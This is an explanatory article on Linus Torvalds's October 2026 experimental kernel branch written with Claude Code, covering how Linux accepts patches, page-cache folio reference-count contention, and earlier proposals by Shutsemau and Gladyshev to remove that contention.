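# Linus Torvalds's use of Claude Code to write Linux kernel patches (October 2026)

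## What Torvalds did in October 2026 and how kernel code is made

Linux is an operating-system kernel, the core program that manages memory, files and hardware for the other programs on a computer. It runs most web servers and, as part of Android, most smartphones. Linus Torvalds began writing it in 1991 as a student in Helsinki, and he still makes the final decision on what goes into it.

In October 2026 Torvalds published eight experimental patches (proposed changes to the source code) that Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, had written under his direction. They concern programs in which many threads (streams of execution that can run at the same time on different processor cores) read the same file. One such test ran about three times as fast on his laptop with the patches. He made the patches public but did not add them to Linux. Some coverage did not clearly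 distinguish between the two, and the difference is easy to miss without knowing how kernel developers normally work.

### From Prague to the 7.3 release

On Friday 9 October, Torvalds appeared in conversation with Dirk Hohndel, a long-time friend who heads Ericsson Software Technology, at Open Source Summit Europe in Prague. They discussed AI, among other subjects, and Torvalds spoke warmly of it, according to *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026).

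Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026) describes a commit of 10 October titled "mm: read from the page cache without folio references". A commit is a change recorded in Git, the version-control system Torvalds wrote for kernel work in 2005, along with a message in which the author explains the change. In the title, "mm" refers to the kernel's memory-management code. The page cache is the kernel's in-memory copy of recently used file data, which the kernel manages in units called folios, each made up of one or more adjacent memory pages. A reader normally takes a reference on a folio by adding one to a counter, which stops the kernel from freeing the memory while the reader still needs it. The patches let some reads skip that step.

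Torvalds put the work on a new branch, a separate line of development, in torvalds/linux.git, the repository from which Linux releases come. He called the branch `noref-filemap-read-with-llm`. "Noref" is short for "no reference", "filemap" is the kernel source file that handles cached reads, and an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind Claude Code. The branch held a series of eight patches on top of 7.3-rc6, the sixth weekly test version of Linux 7.3, plus some fixes. Rudra notes that Torvalds did not name a target release for the series in the commit message. According to Linuxiac, much of the message lists problems that he had not resolved.

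On Sunday 11 October, Torvalds released 7.3-rc7 about six hours late. In his announcement, which lacyc3 (2026) translated into Hungarian in *Megjelent a Linux 7.3-rc7*, he blamed plain incompetence. He wrote that he was worn out after the Kernel Maintainers Summit and the Linux Plumbers Conference and had spent the whole day believing it was Saturday. The announcement does not mention the new branch.

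Phoronix, a news site that follows kernel development closely, found the branch while Torvalds was preparing that release, and wider coverage began on Monday 12 October. OpenNET published *Линус Торвальдс экспериментирует с генерацией изменений к ядру через AI* (2026) at 06:49 Moscow time. It could not tell whether Torvalds meant to move the change into the main branch or was only experimenting for himself. Linuxiac and Rudra followed later that day. On 13 October, Golberg (2026) reported in *Le créateur de Linux a utilisé Claude Code* that Torvalds had published the series in his own repository and nothing had been merged. Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October.

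It is not clear whether Torvalds also emailed the patches to a public mailing list for review, which kernel developers call "posting" them. Tom's Hardware's 16 October article is headlined *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*, but it describes a development branch. Rudra, Linuxiac and OpenNET all link to the commit in the repository, and none of them cites an email. Torvalds most likely pushed the branch to his public repository and did not email the patches. If he did email them, the date is not known.

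The word "first" in that headline is wrong too. It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* reports that in August 2026 Torvalds used an AI tool to track down a bug in a graphics driver, which took 18 boots and ended in a one-line fix. Brown (2027) reports in *Zack's Kernel News* that by September Torvalds was talking openly about using language models in kernel work. The October branch was a much bigger job than the August fix because it changes how the kernel protects memory that programs are reading.

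### How a change normally gets into Linux

Willison (2026) quotes Torvalds calling himself "the top-level maintainer". A maintainer is a developer responsible for reviewing and accepting changes to one part of the kernel, such as a family of drivers, a filesystem or memory management. Torvalds sits above these maintainers and accepts or refuses the changes they send him. This is most of his work on Linux, and he writes comparatively little of the code himself.

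Torvalds relies on the maintainers' judgement for most changes, because no one person could review them all in a release cycle of nine or ten weeks. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, counts 18,765 commits in Linux 7.3, excluding those that only join branches. They came from 3,021 developers, 807 of whom had never contributed before.

A kernel change starts as an email. On 17 October 2025, almost exactly a year before the Claude Code branch, Shutsemau (2025), in *[PATCH] mm/filemap*, proposed a different way to speed up short reads from the page cache. Kiryl Shutsemau addressed the patch to seven people, including Torvalds and Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management code. Shutsemau also copied three public mailing lists, which cover memory management, filesystems and the kernel as a whole. Any subscriber could read the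 patch and object to it.

Ten days later Hugh Dickins, another kernel developer, objected that the patch "makes a fundamental change to speculative page cache assumptions". These assumptions are the rules that let the kernel look up a folio before checking that it is still the right one. Torvalds (2025) agreed the same day, but said he was surprised that people found this scary, since the existing code did things he considered far more subtle. Such exchanges are ordinary in kernel review, which happens in public and in writing. Torvalds is one participant among others, though his opinion carries a lot of weight. An author who gets such comments usually revises the patch and sends it again, sometimes many times.

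Once reviewers are satisfied, the responsible maintainer adds the patch to their own tree, which is another Git repository. Changes to memory management go to Morton's tree. A separate tree called linux-next combines the maintainers' trees every working day, so clashes between them show up early.

The merge window then opens for about two weeks right after each release. It is the only time in the cycle when Torvalds takes new features and redesigns into mainline, the official source tree from which he makes releases. Maintainers send him pull requests, and he merges whole batches of patches at once. A merge by Torvalds (2026) on 21 August brought in Morton's batch for Linux 7.3. It included a naming cleanup by Dev Jain and work by Chi Zhiling that removed unnecessary lookups from the page-cache code, which Morton summed up as a small speed-up. So a patch to make cached reads faster entered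 Linux 7.3 by the usual route, through Morton. For the previous release, a merge by Torvalds (2026) on 23 June also brought in memory-management updates from Morton, each listed with its author's name.

The merge window closes with the first release candidate, or rc. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux 7.3-rc1* (2026) dates that candidate to 30–31 August and describes it as the starting point for testing the newly merged code. A new candidate follows roughly every Sunday. During these weeks Torvalds wants only fixes, and late in the cycle he wants mainly fixes for regressions, which are things that worked in an earlier version and have stopped working. Neowin's *Linus Torvalds loses patience with AI-generated code fixes bloating the Linux kernel* reports that he has complained about developers who use AI tools to find minor flaws and then send fixes late in the cycle, even though those fixes could have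 waited.

7.3-rc7 is an example of a late release candidate. About half of it was self-tests, many of which accompanied small fixes for bugs in mounting filesystems. Half of the remaining changes were to drivers, and the rest were scattered across the kernel. Torvalds wrote, in lacyc3's translation, that he would have liked a smaller candidate but would not delay the final version because of its size. When he is less comfortable, he adds an eighth candidate and releases the final version a week later.

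In an earlier talk with Hohndel, shortly after Linux 7.1-rc4 came out, Torvalds said the process had stayed the same for about 20 years, since the move to Git, though it was now handling more code. *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development* reports his estimate that the two most recent releases contained about 20% more commits than had been usual for many years.

### Why the branch is not part of Linux

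Almost none of this had happened to the eight patches when the news stories appeared. Morton had not sent them to Torvalds in a pull request, and the reports mention no review by anyone except Claude Code and Torvalds. By 10 October the merge window for 7.3 had also been closed for about six weeks, and the next one would not open until 7.3 was released. A change to how the kernel protects memory during reads is the kind that Torvalds refuses from other people at that stage.

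Some readers were confused because the experimental branch is in torvalds/linux.git, the same repository as mainline. A Git repository can hold any number of branches, and the commits on one have no effect on the others until somebody merges them. Mainline is the branch called master. Torvalds labels commits in master "7.3-rc7" and "7.3", and distributions such as Debian and Fedora build their kernels from those labelled versions. The experimental branch split from master shortly after 7.3-rc6. As long as nobody merges it, a kernel built from mainline contains none of the eight patches.

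Kernel developers routinely keep branches like this, usually in their own repositories, which journalists don't watch. Torvalds's repository is the official one, so people can mistake a private experiment there for a decision about Linux. The confusion has some basis, because Torvalds could merge the series without review, and only custom and the certainty of loud complaints would stop him. Any other developer who wanted it in mainline would have to persuade a maintainer and then Torvalds.

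### What Claude Code is

A large language model, on its own, takes in text and produces text. Claude Code is a program that lets one of Anthropic's Claude models work on a developer's computer. The developer usually starts it from a command line in the project's directory and describes the task in ordinary language. The model then searches the source code, opens the files that look relevant, edits them and runs commands, for instance to compile the program or run its tests. It uses the output of each command to choose the next step. If the compiler reports an error, the model can try to fix it and compile again without waiting for the developer. By default, the developer must approve file changes and most commands, but can loosen or tighten these permissions.

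The developer mostly sets the task, checks the results and asks for corrections. On a kernel change, that might mean asking for a particular design, rejecting the first version because it breaks a rule about when memory may be freed, asking for a test program that would expose the fault, and then booting the new kernel on a real machine to see whether it works and how fast it is. Torvalds took the measurements on his own laptop. His statement that Claude Code worked "under my direction" could mean anything from a few broad requests to detailed instructions for every patch, and the news reports do not reproduce what he typed.

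The model he used is also unknown. In the commit message, Torvalds names only "an LLM coding assistant (Claude Code)", and the reports give no further detail. Claude Code lets users choose among several Claude models of different strength and price. His earlier use of AI tools doesn't indicate which one he chose. It's FOSS found no information on the tool used for the August driver fix, and he had used Google's Gemini for a hobby project before that.

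Other developers had used Claude Code on the kernel before Torvalds did. Several months earlier, in the week of Linux 7.1-rc5, Phoronix reported another large batch of kernel fixes that developers had generated or co-written with agents such as Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot.

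## Why threads reading the same file slow each other down

The eight patches remove a small amount of work that the kernel does each time a program reads file data already in memory. This work barely slows a single thread. But when eight threads repeatedly read the same few bytes, it takes up most of their time, because every thread has to change the same number in memory and only one processor core can change it at a time.

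### An ordinary cached read

Fetching data from a solid-state drive takes tens of microseconds, while fetching it from memory takes well under one. The page cache saves that time by keeping file data in memory that would otherwise be unused. All threads and programs that read a file share one cached copy.

A page is usually 4,096 bytes, and a folio holds one or more pages. The kernel keeps a small record for each folio, separate from the data. The record includes flags and a reference count, which is the number of users currently relying on the folio.

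Suppose a thread asks for 16 bytes starting at byte 10,000 of a file. Those bytes are in page 2 (counting from zero), 1,808 bytes from its start. Shutsemau (2025), in *mm/filemap*, lists the steps by which the kernel gets them, which in slightly more detail are:

1. The kernel finds the folio in the file's XArray, a tree-shaped index that leads from page numbers to folios.
2. It calls `folio_try_get()`, which adds one to the folio's reference count unless the count is zero. Zero means that the folio is free or about to be.
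3. It looks in the XArray again to check that the folio still belongs to this file at this position. It also checks a flag which shows that valid data has arrived from the disk.
4. It copies the 16 bytes into the program's own memory.
5. It subtracts one from the reference count, which releases the reference.

The page cache holds its own reference, so a one-page folio that nobody is reading normally has a count of 1. A reader raises the count to 2 and then lowers it back to 1. The kernel frees the memory only when the count reaches zero, which means the cache has given up the folio and every reader has finished with it.

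### What goes wrong without the reference

The kernel can remove a folio from the cache at almost any time, for example because another program has shortened or deleted the file, or because memory is running out.

A thread might be halfway through copying 4,000 bytes of a settings file when the processor switches to other work. Meanwhile, another program could empty the file, and the kernel would remove the folio from the cache. If the thread held no reference to the folio, the kernel could then give the same memory to a mail program, which might store a private message in it. When the thread resumed, it would copy the remaining 2,000 bytes from that memory and end up with half a settings file and part of the message. Nothing would crash, because the memory would still be readable, but the program would get wrong data, possibly data that its user has no right to see.

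The reference prevents this. The kernel can still remove the folio from the file's index, but the count stays above zero until the thread has finished copying, so the kernel can't reuse the memory before then. The thread receives the file's old contents, which is fine because the read began before the file changed. Any scheme that removes the reference has to prevent early reuse in some other way.

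### Speculative references

A folio can be freed and reused after a thread finds it but before the thread raises its count. For example, a thread finds a folio in the XArray. Before it can raise the count, another core removes the folio from the cache, the count drops to zero, and the kernel frees the page and gives it to a different program with a new count of 1. The thread then calls `folio_try_get()`. Because the count is not zero, the call succeeds and raises it to 2. The thread now has a reference to a folio that no longer belongs to its file.

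The thread detects this when it looks in the XArray a second time. In the source code at *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)*, `page_cache_delete()` removes a folio from the cache by overwriting its XArray entry and clearing its link to the file. The thread no longer finds the folio where it was, so it releases the reference and repeats the lookup before copying any data.

The mistaken increment is harmless. The folio's record stays in the same place no matter who uses the page, so the thread only adds one to a counter and doesn't overwrite any data. At worst, the kernel frees the new owner's page a moment late.

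In an odder case, the kernel frees the page, reuses it and puts it back in the same slot of the same file before the thread checks. Programmers call this an ABA problem, because a value that goes from A to B and back to A looks as if it never changed. Torvalds explained in a June 2026 message that it does no harm here, because the thread already holds its reference by the time of the check, which only has to confirm that the folio is the right one now.

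Kernel developers call this a speculative reference, because the thread takes it before knowing that it has the right folio. Torvalds traced the technique to a July 2008 patch series by Nick Piggin that began with "mm: speculative page references". Until then, a reader had to lock the file's index while looking up a page, so all the readers of a file competed for the lock. Piggin's patches let them look up pages without it. Readers still had to change the page's reference count, which is the shared location that slows them down today.

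The function was originally called `page_cache_get_speculative()`, which Torvalds thinks was a better name because it made clear that success was only provisional. Similar code elsewhere in the kernel usually relies on RCU, a mechanism that delays freeing old data until its readers have finished, and in that code a successful attempt to take a reference is final. Torvalds pointed out in October 2025 that the page-cache code looks the same but works differently, because the kernel does not delay freeing folios in this way. He was not convinced that every function calling `folio_try_get()` allowed for that. One of them, `deferred_split_scan()`, seemed to him to treat success as proof that the folio was valid.

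### How a counter travels between cores

A core adds one to a number by reading it, computing the sum and writing the result back. If two cores do this to the same count at the same time, both may read 1 and write 2, although the count should be 3. When the two readers finish and each subtract one, the count falls to zero and the kernel frees the folio while the page cache is still using it.

The kernel avoids this with atomic operations. An atomic operation reads, changes and writes a value as a single step, which no other core can interrupt or see half done. Raising a folio's count takes slightly more than an atomic addition, because the kernel must not raise a count of zero. A core usually reads the count, then uses a compare-and-exchange instruction, which writes the new value only if the count still equals the value the core read. If another core has changed the count, the first core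 has to try again.

On its own this takes little time. It becomes slow because of the way processors handle memory. Each core has small private caches (hardware caches, unrelated to the page cache), and data moves between them in blocks called cache lines, usually 64 bytes long. Any number of cores can keep a copy of the same line as long as they only read it. Before a core can change a line, it must have the only valid copy, so all the other copies are invalidated. The next core that needs the line has to get it from that core.

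In this example, two cores, A and B, each read 16 bytes from the same folio at about the same time. Core A used the counter last, so it starts with the cache line.

| Event | Reference count | Cache line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody is reading | 1 | in core A |
| Core A takes a reference | 2 | stays in core A |
| Core B takes a reference | 3 | moves from A to B |
| Core A finishes copying and releases | 2 | moves from B to A |
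| Core B finishes copying and releases | 1 | moves from A to B |

If both cores go on reading, the line keeps moving back and forth between them, which kernel developers call cache line bouncing. An atomic operation takes very roughly 20 processor cycles when the core already owns the line, and perhaps a hundred or more when the line has to come from another core on the same chip. It can take several hundred when the line moves between separate processors in a large server. Copying 16 bytes takes only a few cycles. These times vary a lot from machine to machine. When Torvalds asked other developers in March 2026 to try a change to this counter, he warned that the results would depend on the whole memory subsystem as well as the core.

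The threads slow each other down only because each has to record that it is reading. None of them changes the file, and the 16 bytes they read are on a different cache line from that record. Every core can keep a copy of that line, so sharing the data adds almost no delay.

When eight threads each do one read, they change the counter 16 times, and these changes have to happen one after another. If each change takes *t* seconds, including the time to move the line, the machine cannot complete more than 1/(2*t*) reads per second, however many cores it has. If *t* is 50 nanoseconds, for example, the limit is 10 million reads per second, about the rate Torvalds's laptop reached before the patches. Delays that arise when several cores need to change the same line are called contention. Adding cores can make contention worse, because the line has to move between more of them and more compare-and-exchange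 attempts fail.

Torvalds's laptop has four cores, each running two threads at once. The two threads on a core share its private caches, so the cache line doesn't have to move when one of them changes the counter right after the other. On a server with dozens of cores, a much smaller share of the changes would avoid moving the line.

The counter also shares its line with other parts of the folio's record, such as the flag for valid data. A core reading only the flag may have to fetch the whole line from another core that has just changed the count.

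### Different files and larger reads

Threads that read different files use different folios, each with its own counter. Each counter can then stay in the cache of the core using it, so the atomic operations remain fast. Shutsemau measured the difference this makes on the kernel without the patch, comparing 16 threads that all read one file with 16 threads that read different files. Speeds are in mebibytes (1,048,576 bytes) per second.

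| File size | Bytes per read | Same file | Different files | Different ÷ same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 KB | 1 | 10.96 | 27.56 | 2.5 |
| 4 KB | 256 | 2,798 | 7,009.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 KB | 4,096 | 43,700 | 103,800 | 2.4 |
| 1 MB | 1 | 26.38 | 27.34 | 1.04 |
| 1 MB | 4,096 | 94,420 | 100,520 | 1.06 |
| 1 MB | 32,768 | 386,000 | 402,400 | 1.04 |

A 4 KB file fits in a single page, so all 16 threads must use the same counter, and they are 2.5 times slower than threads that each read their own file. With a 1 MB file the difference almost disappears, even for single-byte reads, probably because the file occupies many folios and the threads are mostly reading different ones at any given moment. The slowdown therefore depends on whether threads read the same folio at the same time.

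In principle, large reads should also suffer less, because the kernel changes the counter twice per folio regardless of how many bytes it copies. But 4,096 bytes is too few to help much, as the third row of the table shows. If all 16 threads were running at once, copying 4,096 bytes instead of one added only about 50 nanoseconds to each read when the threads read different files, while sharing a file added more than 800. A read would have to copy tens of kilobytes from one folio before the copying took as long as the waiting. The small gap for 32,768-byte reads of the 1 MB file doesn't prove much about read size, because one-byte reads of that file have an equally small gap.

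### What 99.92% refers to

A measurement in Torvalds's commit message for the October 2026 patches points to the reference count as the source of the contention. Antipov (2026) reports in *Линус Торвальдс доверил ядро Linux нейросети. Результат удивил даже скептиков* that with eight threads reading 16 bytes from one file, the reference count accounted for 99.92% of the "load HITM" events Torvalds recorded.

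A load HITM (short for "hit modified") occurs when a core tries to read a cache line whose current version is in another core's cache because that core has modified it. It is a sign that the line is bouncing. Torvalds probably used `perf c2c` (for "cache to cache") here, a Linux profiling tool that samples these events and shows which memory addresses they involve.

The figure means that when a core had to fetch a modified line from another core, the line nearly always held this counter. It doesn't measure how long the cores waited. A program could have a thousand HITMs in an hour, 999 of them on one counter, without slowing down noticeably.

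The 99.92% figure is a share of HITM events, not of running time. OpenNET misreported it as the share of time spent waiting for access to the counter rather than reading. *Линус Торвальдс тестирует использование искусственного интеллекта для создания изменений в ядре* (stuzer, 2026) repeated the claim, citing OpenNET. Antipov, writing a day later, made the distinction explicit.

The measured speedup also rules out the OpenNET version. If the threads had spent 99.92% of their time waiting for the counter, only 0.08% would have gone on everything else, and removing the wait would have made the test about 1,250 times as fast. The test became about three times as fast, which would fit a wait of around two-thirds of the running time, assuming that the patches changed nothing else that affected its speed.

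A program can become slower even as its HITM count falls. In an automated kernel test report on a change to lockref, which combines a lock with a reference count, HITMs fell by 13.6%, from 36,567 to 31,591, but the benchmark ran 33.7% slower.

### Where the pattern can occur

Tom's Hardware mentions shared libraries, databases and web servers as cases where many processors may read the same file.

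Shared libraries are files of code that many programs use. When a program starts on a typical 64-bit Linux system, the loader reads the first 832 bytes of each library the program needs to learn the file's layout. A machine starting many short-lived programs on many cores therefore reads the beginning of the standard C library repeatedly. Reading most of the rest of a library causes less slowdown, because the loader maps it into the program's memory. The kernel takes a reference when it sets up the mapping, and after that the program can read the data without updating the counter.

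Among databases, SQLite closely resembles Torvalds's test. In its default mode, it reads 16 bytes near the start of the file at the beginning of a transaction to check whether another process has changed the database. Many processes using one database would therefore all read the same folio. They would also compete for SQLite's file locks, though, so a faster read might not help them much. Large database systems often keep their own cache and bypass the kernel's. In web servers, contention is most likely when many worker threads serve the same small file.

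Real programs usually do other work between reads, which gives the counter time to move and leaves fewer cores waiting for it, so the slowdown should normally be smaller than in a test that only reads. It has still caused trouble in practice. According to Rudra, the kernel developer Matthew Wilcox raised the problem in 2024 because of a customer's workload. In the October 2025 discussion, Torvalds objected to calling it "a niche case" when it was a known problem for at least one real customer, and wrote that he had seen "*way* more niche than that".

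## Earlier attempts to remove the shared counter, 2024 to 2026

Kernel developers knew about the contended reference count, and had most of the ideas for dealing with it, well before Claude Code wrote any patches. One idea was to copy the data without taking a reference, then check that the copy had been safe. Another was to delay the reuse of folios so that readers would not need a reference. Some developers also tried to keep the counter but make each change to it faster. By the summer of 2026, developers had written code for copying without a reference and for the faster counter.

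### A customer's log file

In February 2024 Luis Chamberlain asked how fast reading and writing through the page cache could get, and wanted to discuss this at that year's summit for storage, filesystem and memory-management developers (*Measuring limits and enhancing buffered IO*, Chamberlain 2024). On 25 February Matthew Wilcox replied with a case that nobody had optimised yet, random 64-byte reads, in which updating the page's reference count was the bottleneck.

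The case came from a customer whose system, as Wilcox remembered it, logged millions of 64-byte entries per second and occasionally had to read one written in the last few seconds. The customer had already changed its kernel to avoid the reference count and had measured a speedup. In that kernel, a thread looked up the page, copied the data into a temporary buffer without taking a reference, and looked the page up again. If the page was still there, the thread passed the data to the program.

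Wilcox also pointed out a flaw in this method. Between the two lookups, the kernel could free the page, use it for something sensitive, free it again and put it back in the same place in the same file. The second lookup would find the right page, but the buffer would hold someone else's data. Wilcox thought the kernel needed a sequence counter to detect this.

Torvalds was not impressed at first ("Please stop the cray-cray"). He argued that in normal use, many processor cores do not constantly access the same cached page, so the slow movement of cache lines doesn't happen. He also thought developers were misreading their profiles, because an atomic operation on x86 processors has to wait for earlier work to finish, and a profiler tends to attribute delays to it that began elsewhere. The next day he added that entering the kernel for a tiny read should take orders of magnitude longer than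 two atomic operations, particularly with the protections against processor flaws now in kernels. Wilcox conceded part of this, saying that the customer's measurements came from an old kernel without those protections, on a dedicated machine that would probably run with them turned off anyway, which made it more of a special case.

Torvalds's point about profiles was reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the tests Shutsemau published 20 months later. Those tests showed the slowdown by measuring how much data the threads read rather than where a profiler attributed the time.

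### The sketch Torvalds wrote

The question kept bothering Torvalds, and later on 26 February he posted a patch that he described as "TOTALLY UNTESTED CRAP". He had noticed that the function for cached reads already set aside 128 bytes on the kernel stack (a small area of working memory) for a list of folios. A very short read could use that space as its temporary buffer before the function needed it for the list.

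The patch applied only to reads of less than 128 bytes that stayed within one page. The kernel would find the folio, check that it held valid data, copy the bytes into the buffer and then check that the file's index still pointed to the same folio. If any check failed, it would do an ordinary read, taking a reference to the folio. This was essentially the customer's method, including the flaw Wilcox had described. Torvalds acknowledged the flaw but doubted that it mattered in practice.

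About an hour later he reported that the patched kernel booted. He had tested it on a 32-core machine with 64 threads, each reading the same 64 bytes in a loop, but had only looked at the profile and had not measured the speed. He was not convinced that the patch made a difference and suspected that it was all for "an edge-case of an edge-case". He left it to anyone who wanted to take it further.

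In *Measuring and improving buffered I/O*, Edge (2024) reported from the summit that Kent Overstreet, a filesystem developer, had tested the patch and found a 25% improvement. That figure is doubtful. Wilcox questioned it on the mailing list because Overstreet had measured 4 KB reads, which are far too long for the patch to affect.

At the summit, Ted Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 filesystem, said he knew of no real application that needed random 64-byte reads. Wilcox answered that the problem came from a real customer. Edge's article described the customer as large, but Wilcox wrote in a comment under it that the customer was neither large nor his own, though it had noticed the overhead of the reference count. Torvalds did not want to push the patch further, and Chamberlain was still testing whether it crashed. The patch did not go into mainline.

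### Fast short reads

Shutsemau's patch of October 2025, called "fast short reads", turned the sketch into something much closer to finished code. Shutsemau credited Torvalds as co-developer, and several of the checks are the same in both. There are two main differences. The buffer is bigger, at 1,024 bytes, and each file has the sequence counter that Wilcox had asked for. The kernel changes this counter whenever it removes one of the file's folios from the page cache. A short read then works as follows:

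1. The kernel notes the value of the file's deletion counter. If a removal is under way at that moment, it does an ordinary read instead.
2. It finds the folio in the file's index and checks that the folio holds valid data. It also checks that the read would not set off other work, such as fetching the next part of the file from disk.
3. It copies the data into a buffer on the kernel stack.
4. It reads the deletion counter again. If the value has changed, it discards the copy and does an ordinary read.
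5. If the value is the same, it copies the data from the buffer to the program's memory.

Suppose the counter is at 40 when a thread starts, and another program empties the file while the thread is copying. The kernel adds one to the counter, removes the folio, and adds one again. The thread then reads 42 and discards what it copied, even if the same folio has since returned to the same place in the file. The counter therefore detects the case that the customer's method misses.

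The threads still share a number, but they only read it, so every core can keep its own copy of the cache line until the kernel removes a folio. The approach works poorly for a large file when memory is short and the kernel is constantly removing the file's folios. The whole file has one counter, so each removal sends every short read in progress on that file back to the ordinary path, even if it was reading a different folio.

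Shutsemau measured the effect with 16 threads, without naming the machine. The table gives the results for 4 KB files in mebibytes per second.

| Bytes per read | Same file, before | Same file, patched | Change | Different files, before | Different files, patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.96 | 30.42 | 2.8 times | 27.56 | 30.4 |
| 32 | 350.8 | 980.6 | 2.8 times | 886.2 | 981.8 |
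| 256 | 2,798 | 7,641.4 | 2.7 times | 7,009.6 | 7,653.6 |
| 1,024 | 10,780 | 29,280 | 2.7 times | 27,040 | 29,320 |
| 4,096 | 43,700 | 48,420 | 1.1 times | 103,800 | 102,000 |

For reads of up to 1,024 bytes, threads that share a file become as fast as threads that each have their own, so the patch removes practically all of the contention. Reads from different files also gain about 10%, because even an uncontended atomic operation takes some time. The patch does not cover reads of 4,096 bytes, and the 11% gain there has no obvious cause. With a 1 MB file, which had little contention before the patch, short reads gained 9% to 19%. Compiling a kernel, which is closer to ordinary work, took 60.6 seconds instead of 61.3, or about 1% less.

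Torvalds said the patch looked good, apart from a coding error and the size of the buffer. The buffer alone took up 1,024 bytes, so the function exceeded the compiler's warning limit for stack use, as automated builds soon confirmed. Torvalds suggested 768 bytes. Shutsemau preferred to switch off the warning for this function, because a smaller buffer would have meant repeating the benchmarks. Morton guessed that 100 bytes would cover most short reads and wanted someone to measure how long they usually are.

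Morton also asked why the data had to go through a buffer at all. Torvalds had evidently tried copying straight into the program's memory, and said that everything booted and looked beautiful in profiles. It was still wrong, because the kernel can only check the counter after copying the data. If the kernel had reused the folio in the meantime, the program might already have received another user's secrets, and overwriting them afterwards would not undo the leak. A lesser problem was that if another program shortened the file during the read, the kernel might report reading 5 bytes but have changed more than 5 bytes of the program's memory. Torvalds said the kernel could prevent the leak by always delaying the reuse of folios until readers had finished, which it did not do.

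### Objections to reading memory that may have changed

Checking the counter after the copy keeps wrong data from reaching the program, but it does not make the copy itself safe. Reviewers found the most serious problems in the copy.

Pedro Falcato raised one of them on 22 October. Linux's secretmem feature gives a program memory that the kernel itself cannot read. If the kernel freed a folio during a fast read and gave the page to secretmem, the copy would hit memory that was no longer accessible. Torvalds replied that checking the counter would catch this, since any garbage would stay in the temporary buffer. Falcato explained that the thread would never reach that check, because trying to read the memory would already have caused a fault. Shutsemau agreed. The fairly simple remedy was to use a kernel copying function that returns an error in such cases instead of crashing.

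David Hildenbrand, another memory-management developer, was worried about a wider range of cases. If a thread held no reference to a folio, the kernel might split the folio or merge it into a larger one while the thread was working out where in it to read, and the thread could end up with a meaningless address. Some memory is also harmful to read even if the read succeeds or fails cleanly. For example, a guest virtual machine must not touch pages it has handed back to the host. Shutsemau pointed out, and Hildenbrand accepted, that checking the page first would not help because its use could change between the check and the read.

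Hugh Dickins, who had complained that the patch changed a basic assumption of the page cache, gave folio migration as an example. Migration moves a folio's contents to a different place in physical memory without calling the function that changes the deletion counter. The kernel sets the old folio's reference count to zero during migration, which keeps ordinary readers away, but a fast read doesn't check the reference count. A thread could therefore copy from the old page after the kernel had reused it, find the deletion counter unchanged and pass the wrong data to the program. Dickins thought that migration would need to change the counter too, and that somebody would have to check every other place where the kernel sets a reference count to zero in this way.

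Torvalds answered the general complaint but not the point about migration. He said the existing code was even subtler, because a thread may raise the count of a page that already belongs to somebody else. Hildenbrand replied that existing readers look at a page's contents only after they have checked that it is the right one and secured it with a reference. If an ordinary reader has the wrong page, it therefore changes only a number in the kernel's own records, which is harmless and easy to undo, whereas a fast read accesses the memory itself and can cause a fault or worse.

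Dave Chinner, a filesystem developer, was concerned about programs that "punch a hole" in a file, which frees part of it and makes that part read as zeros. If the hole covers only part of a folio, the kernel overwrites that part with zeros but leaves the folio in the cache. The deletion counter doesn't change, so a fast read might return a mixture of old data and zeros. Torvalds pointed out that ordinary reads have the same problem, because a reference does not stop anyone from changing the data. Jan Kara confirmed that this happens on ext4. Chinner accepted the point but still considered the mixture a form of data corruption, and noted that the XFS filesystem avoids it by using a lock. Chinner also argued, and Dickins agreed, that a shortcut for such a specialised workload was one more thing to keep in mind for anyone working on already very complicated code.

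The problems Falcato and Dickins raised had known fixes, and the mixing of old and new data that Chinner described was not a new problem. Hildenbrand's objection was harder to answer as long as the kernel could reuse a folio in the middle of a read. On 27 October Torvalds said he would not push the patch very hard, but he still defended its purpose. The patch did not go into mainline. In April 2026 Wilcox was still referring another developer to the original email.

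### Making the counter itself cheaper

In December 2025 Gladyshev, in *mm: improve folio refcount scalability*, proposed that readers should go on taking references, but in a faster way.

In the existing scheme, a reference count of zero marks a folio as free, or as frozen, which means that no thread may take a new reference. A thread must never raise a count of zero, even briefly, so it cannot simply add one. It has to use compare-and-exchange, which often fails when many threads compete.

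Gladyshev used a separate bit in the same number, instead of zero, to mark a folio as frozen. A thread can then add one immediately, with an atomic addition that always succeeds, and check the bit in the result. If the bit is clear, the thread has its reference. If the bit is set, the folio is frozen, and the thread tries once to reset the number before giving up. The rest of the process for taking a reference stays the same, so the change speeds up both short reads and other kernel code that takes references in the same way.

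The change has a theoretical weakness. Each failed attempt on a frozen folio may leave the count one too high, and after about two billion (2³¹) such attempts the count would overflow into the special bit and make the folio look usable. Gladyshev considered this unrealistic but offered to add a stricter check once the count reached 2³⁰. Shutsemau noted that some kernel code adds far more than one at a time, so the overflow would take fewer attempts. Shutsemau liked the idea in general but wanted to hear from people who "actually understand serialization".

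In Gladyshev's benchmark, every thread repeatedly read 64 bytes from the start of one file. The benchmark ran under Linux 6.15 on two machines, one with two 12-core Intel Xeon E5-2690 v3 processors and the other with two 96-core AMD EPYC 9654 processors. Speeds are totals for all threads, in millions of reads per second.

| Machine | Threads | Before | Patched | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
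| Intel | 1 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.1% |
| Intel | 5 | 5.28 | 6.11 | 15.7% |
| Intel | 12 | 6.48 | 8.14 | 25.5% |
| Intel | 24 | 2.33 | 4.53 | 94.7% |
| AMD | 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.4% |
| AMD | 5 | 4.29 | 4.68 | 9.2% |
| AMD | 49 | 1.49 | 1.83 | 23.0% |
| AMD | 353 | 0.77 | 1.35 | 74.7% |

The gain grows with the number of threads and is largest when they run on both processors. But the cache line still has to move between cores because every reader changes the count. On the AMD machine, 353 threads with the patch completed less than a third as many reads in total as 5 threads without it. Shutsemau's patch avoided this because its readers changed no shared data. Gladyshev's would have been easier to combine with the rest of the kernel, since every reader would hold a reference to a folio before touching its contents.

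### A counter that reaches zero twice

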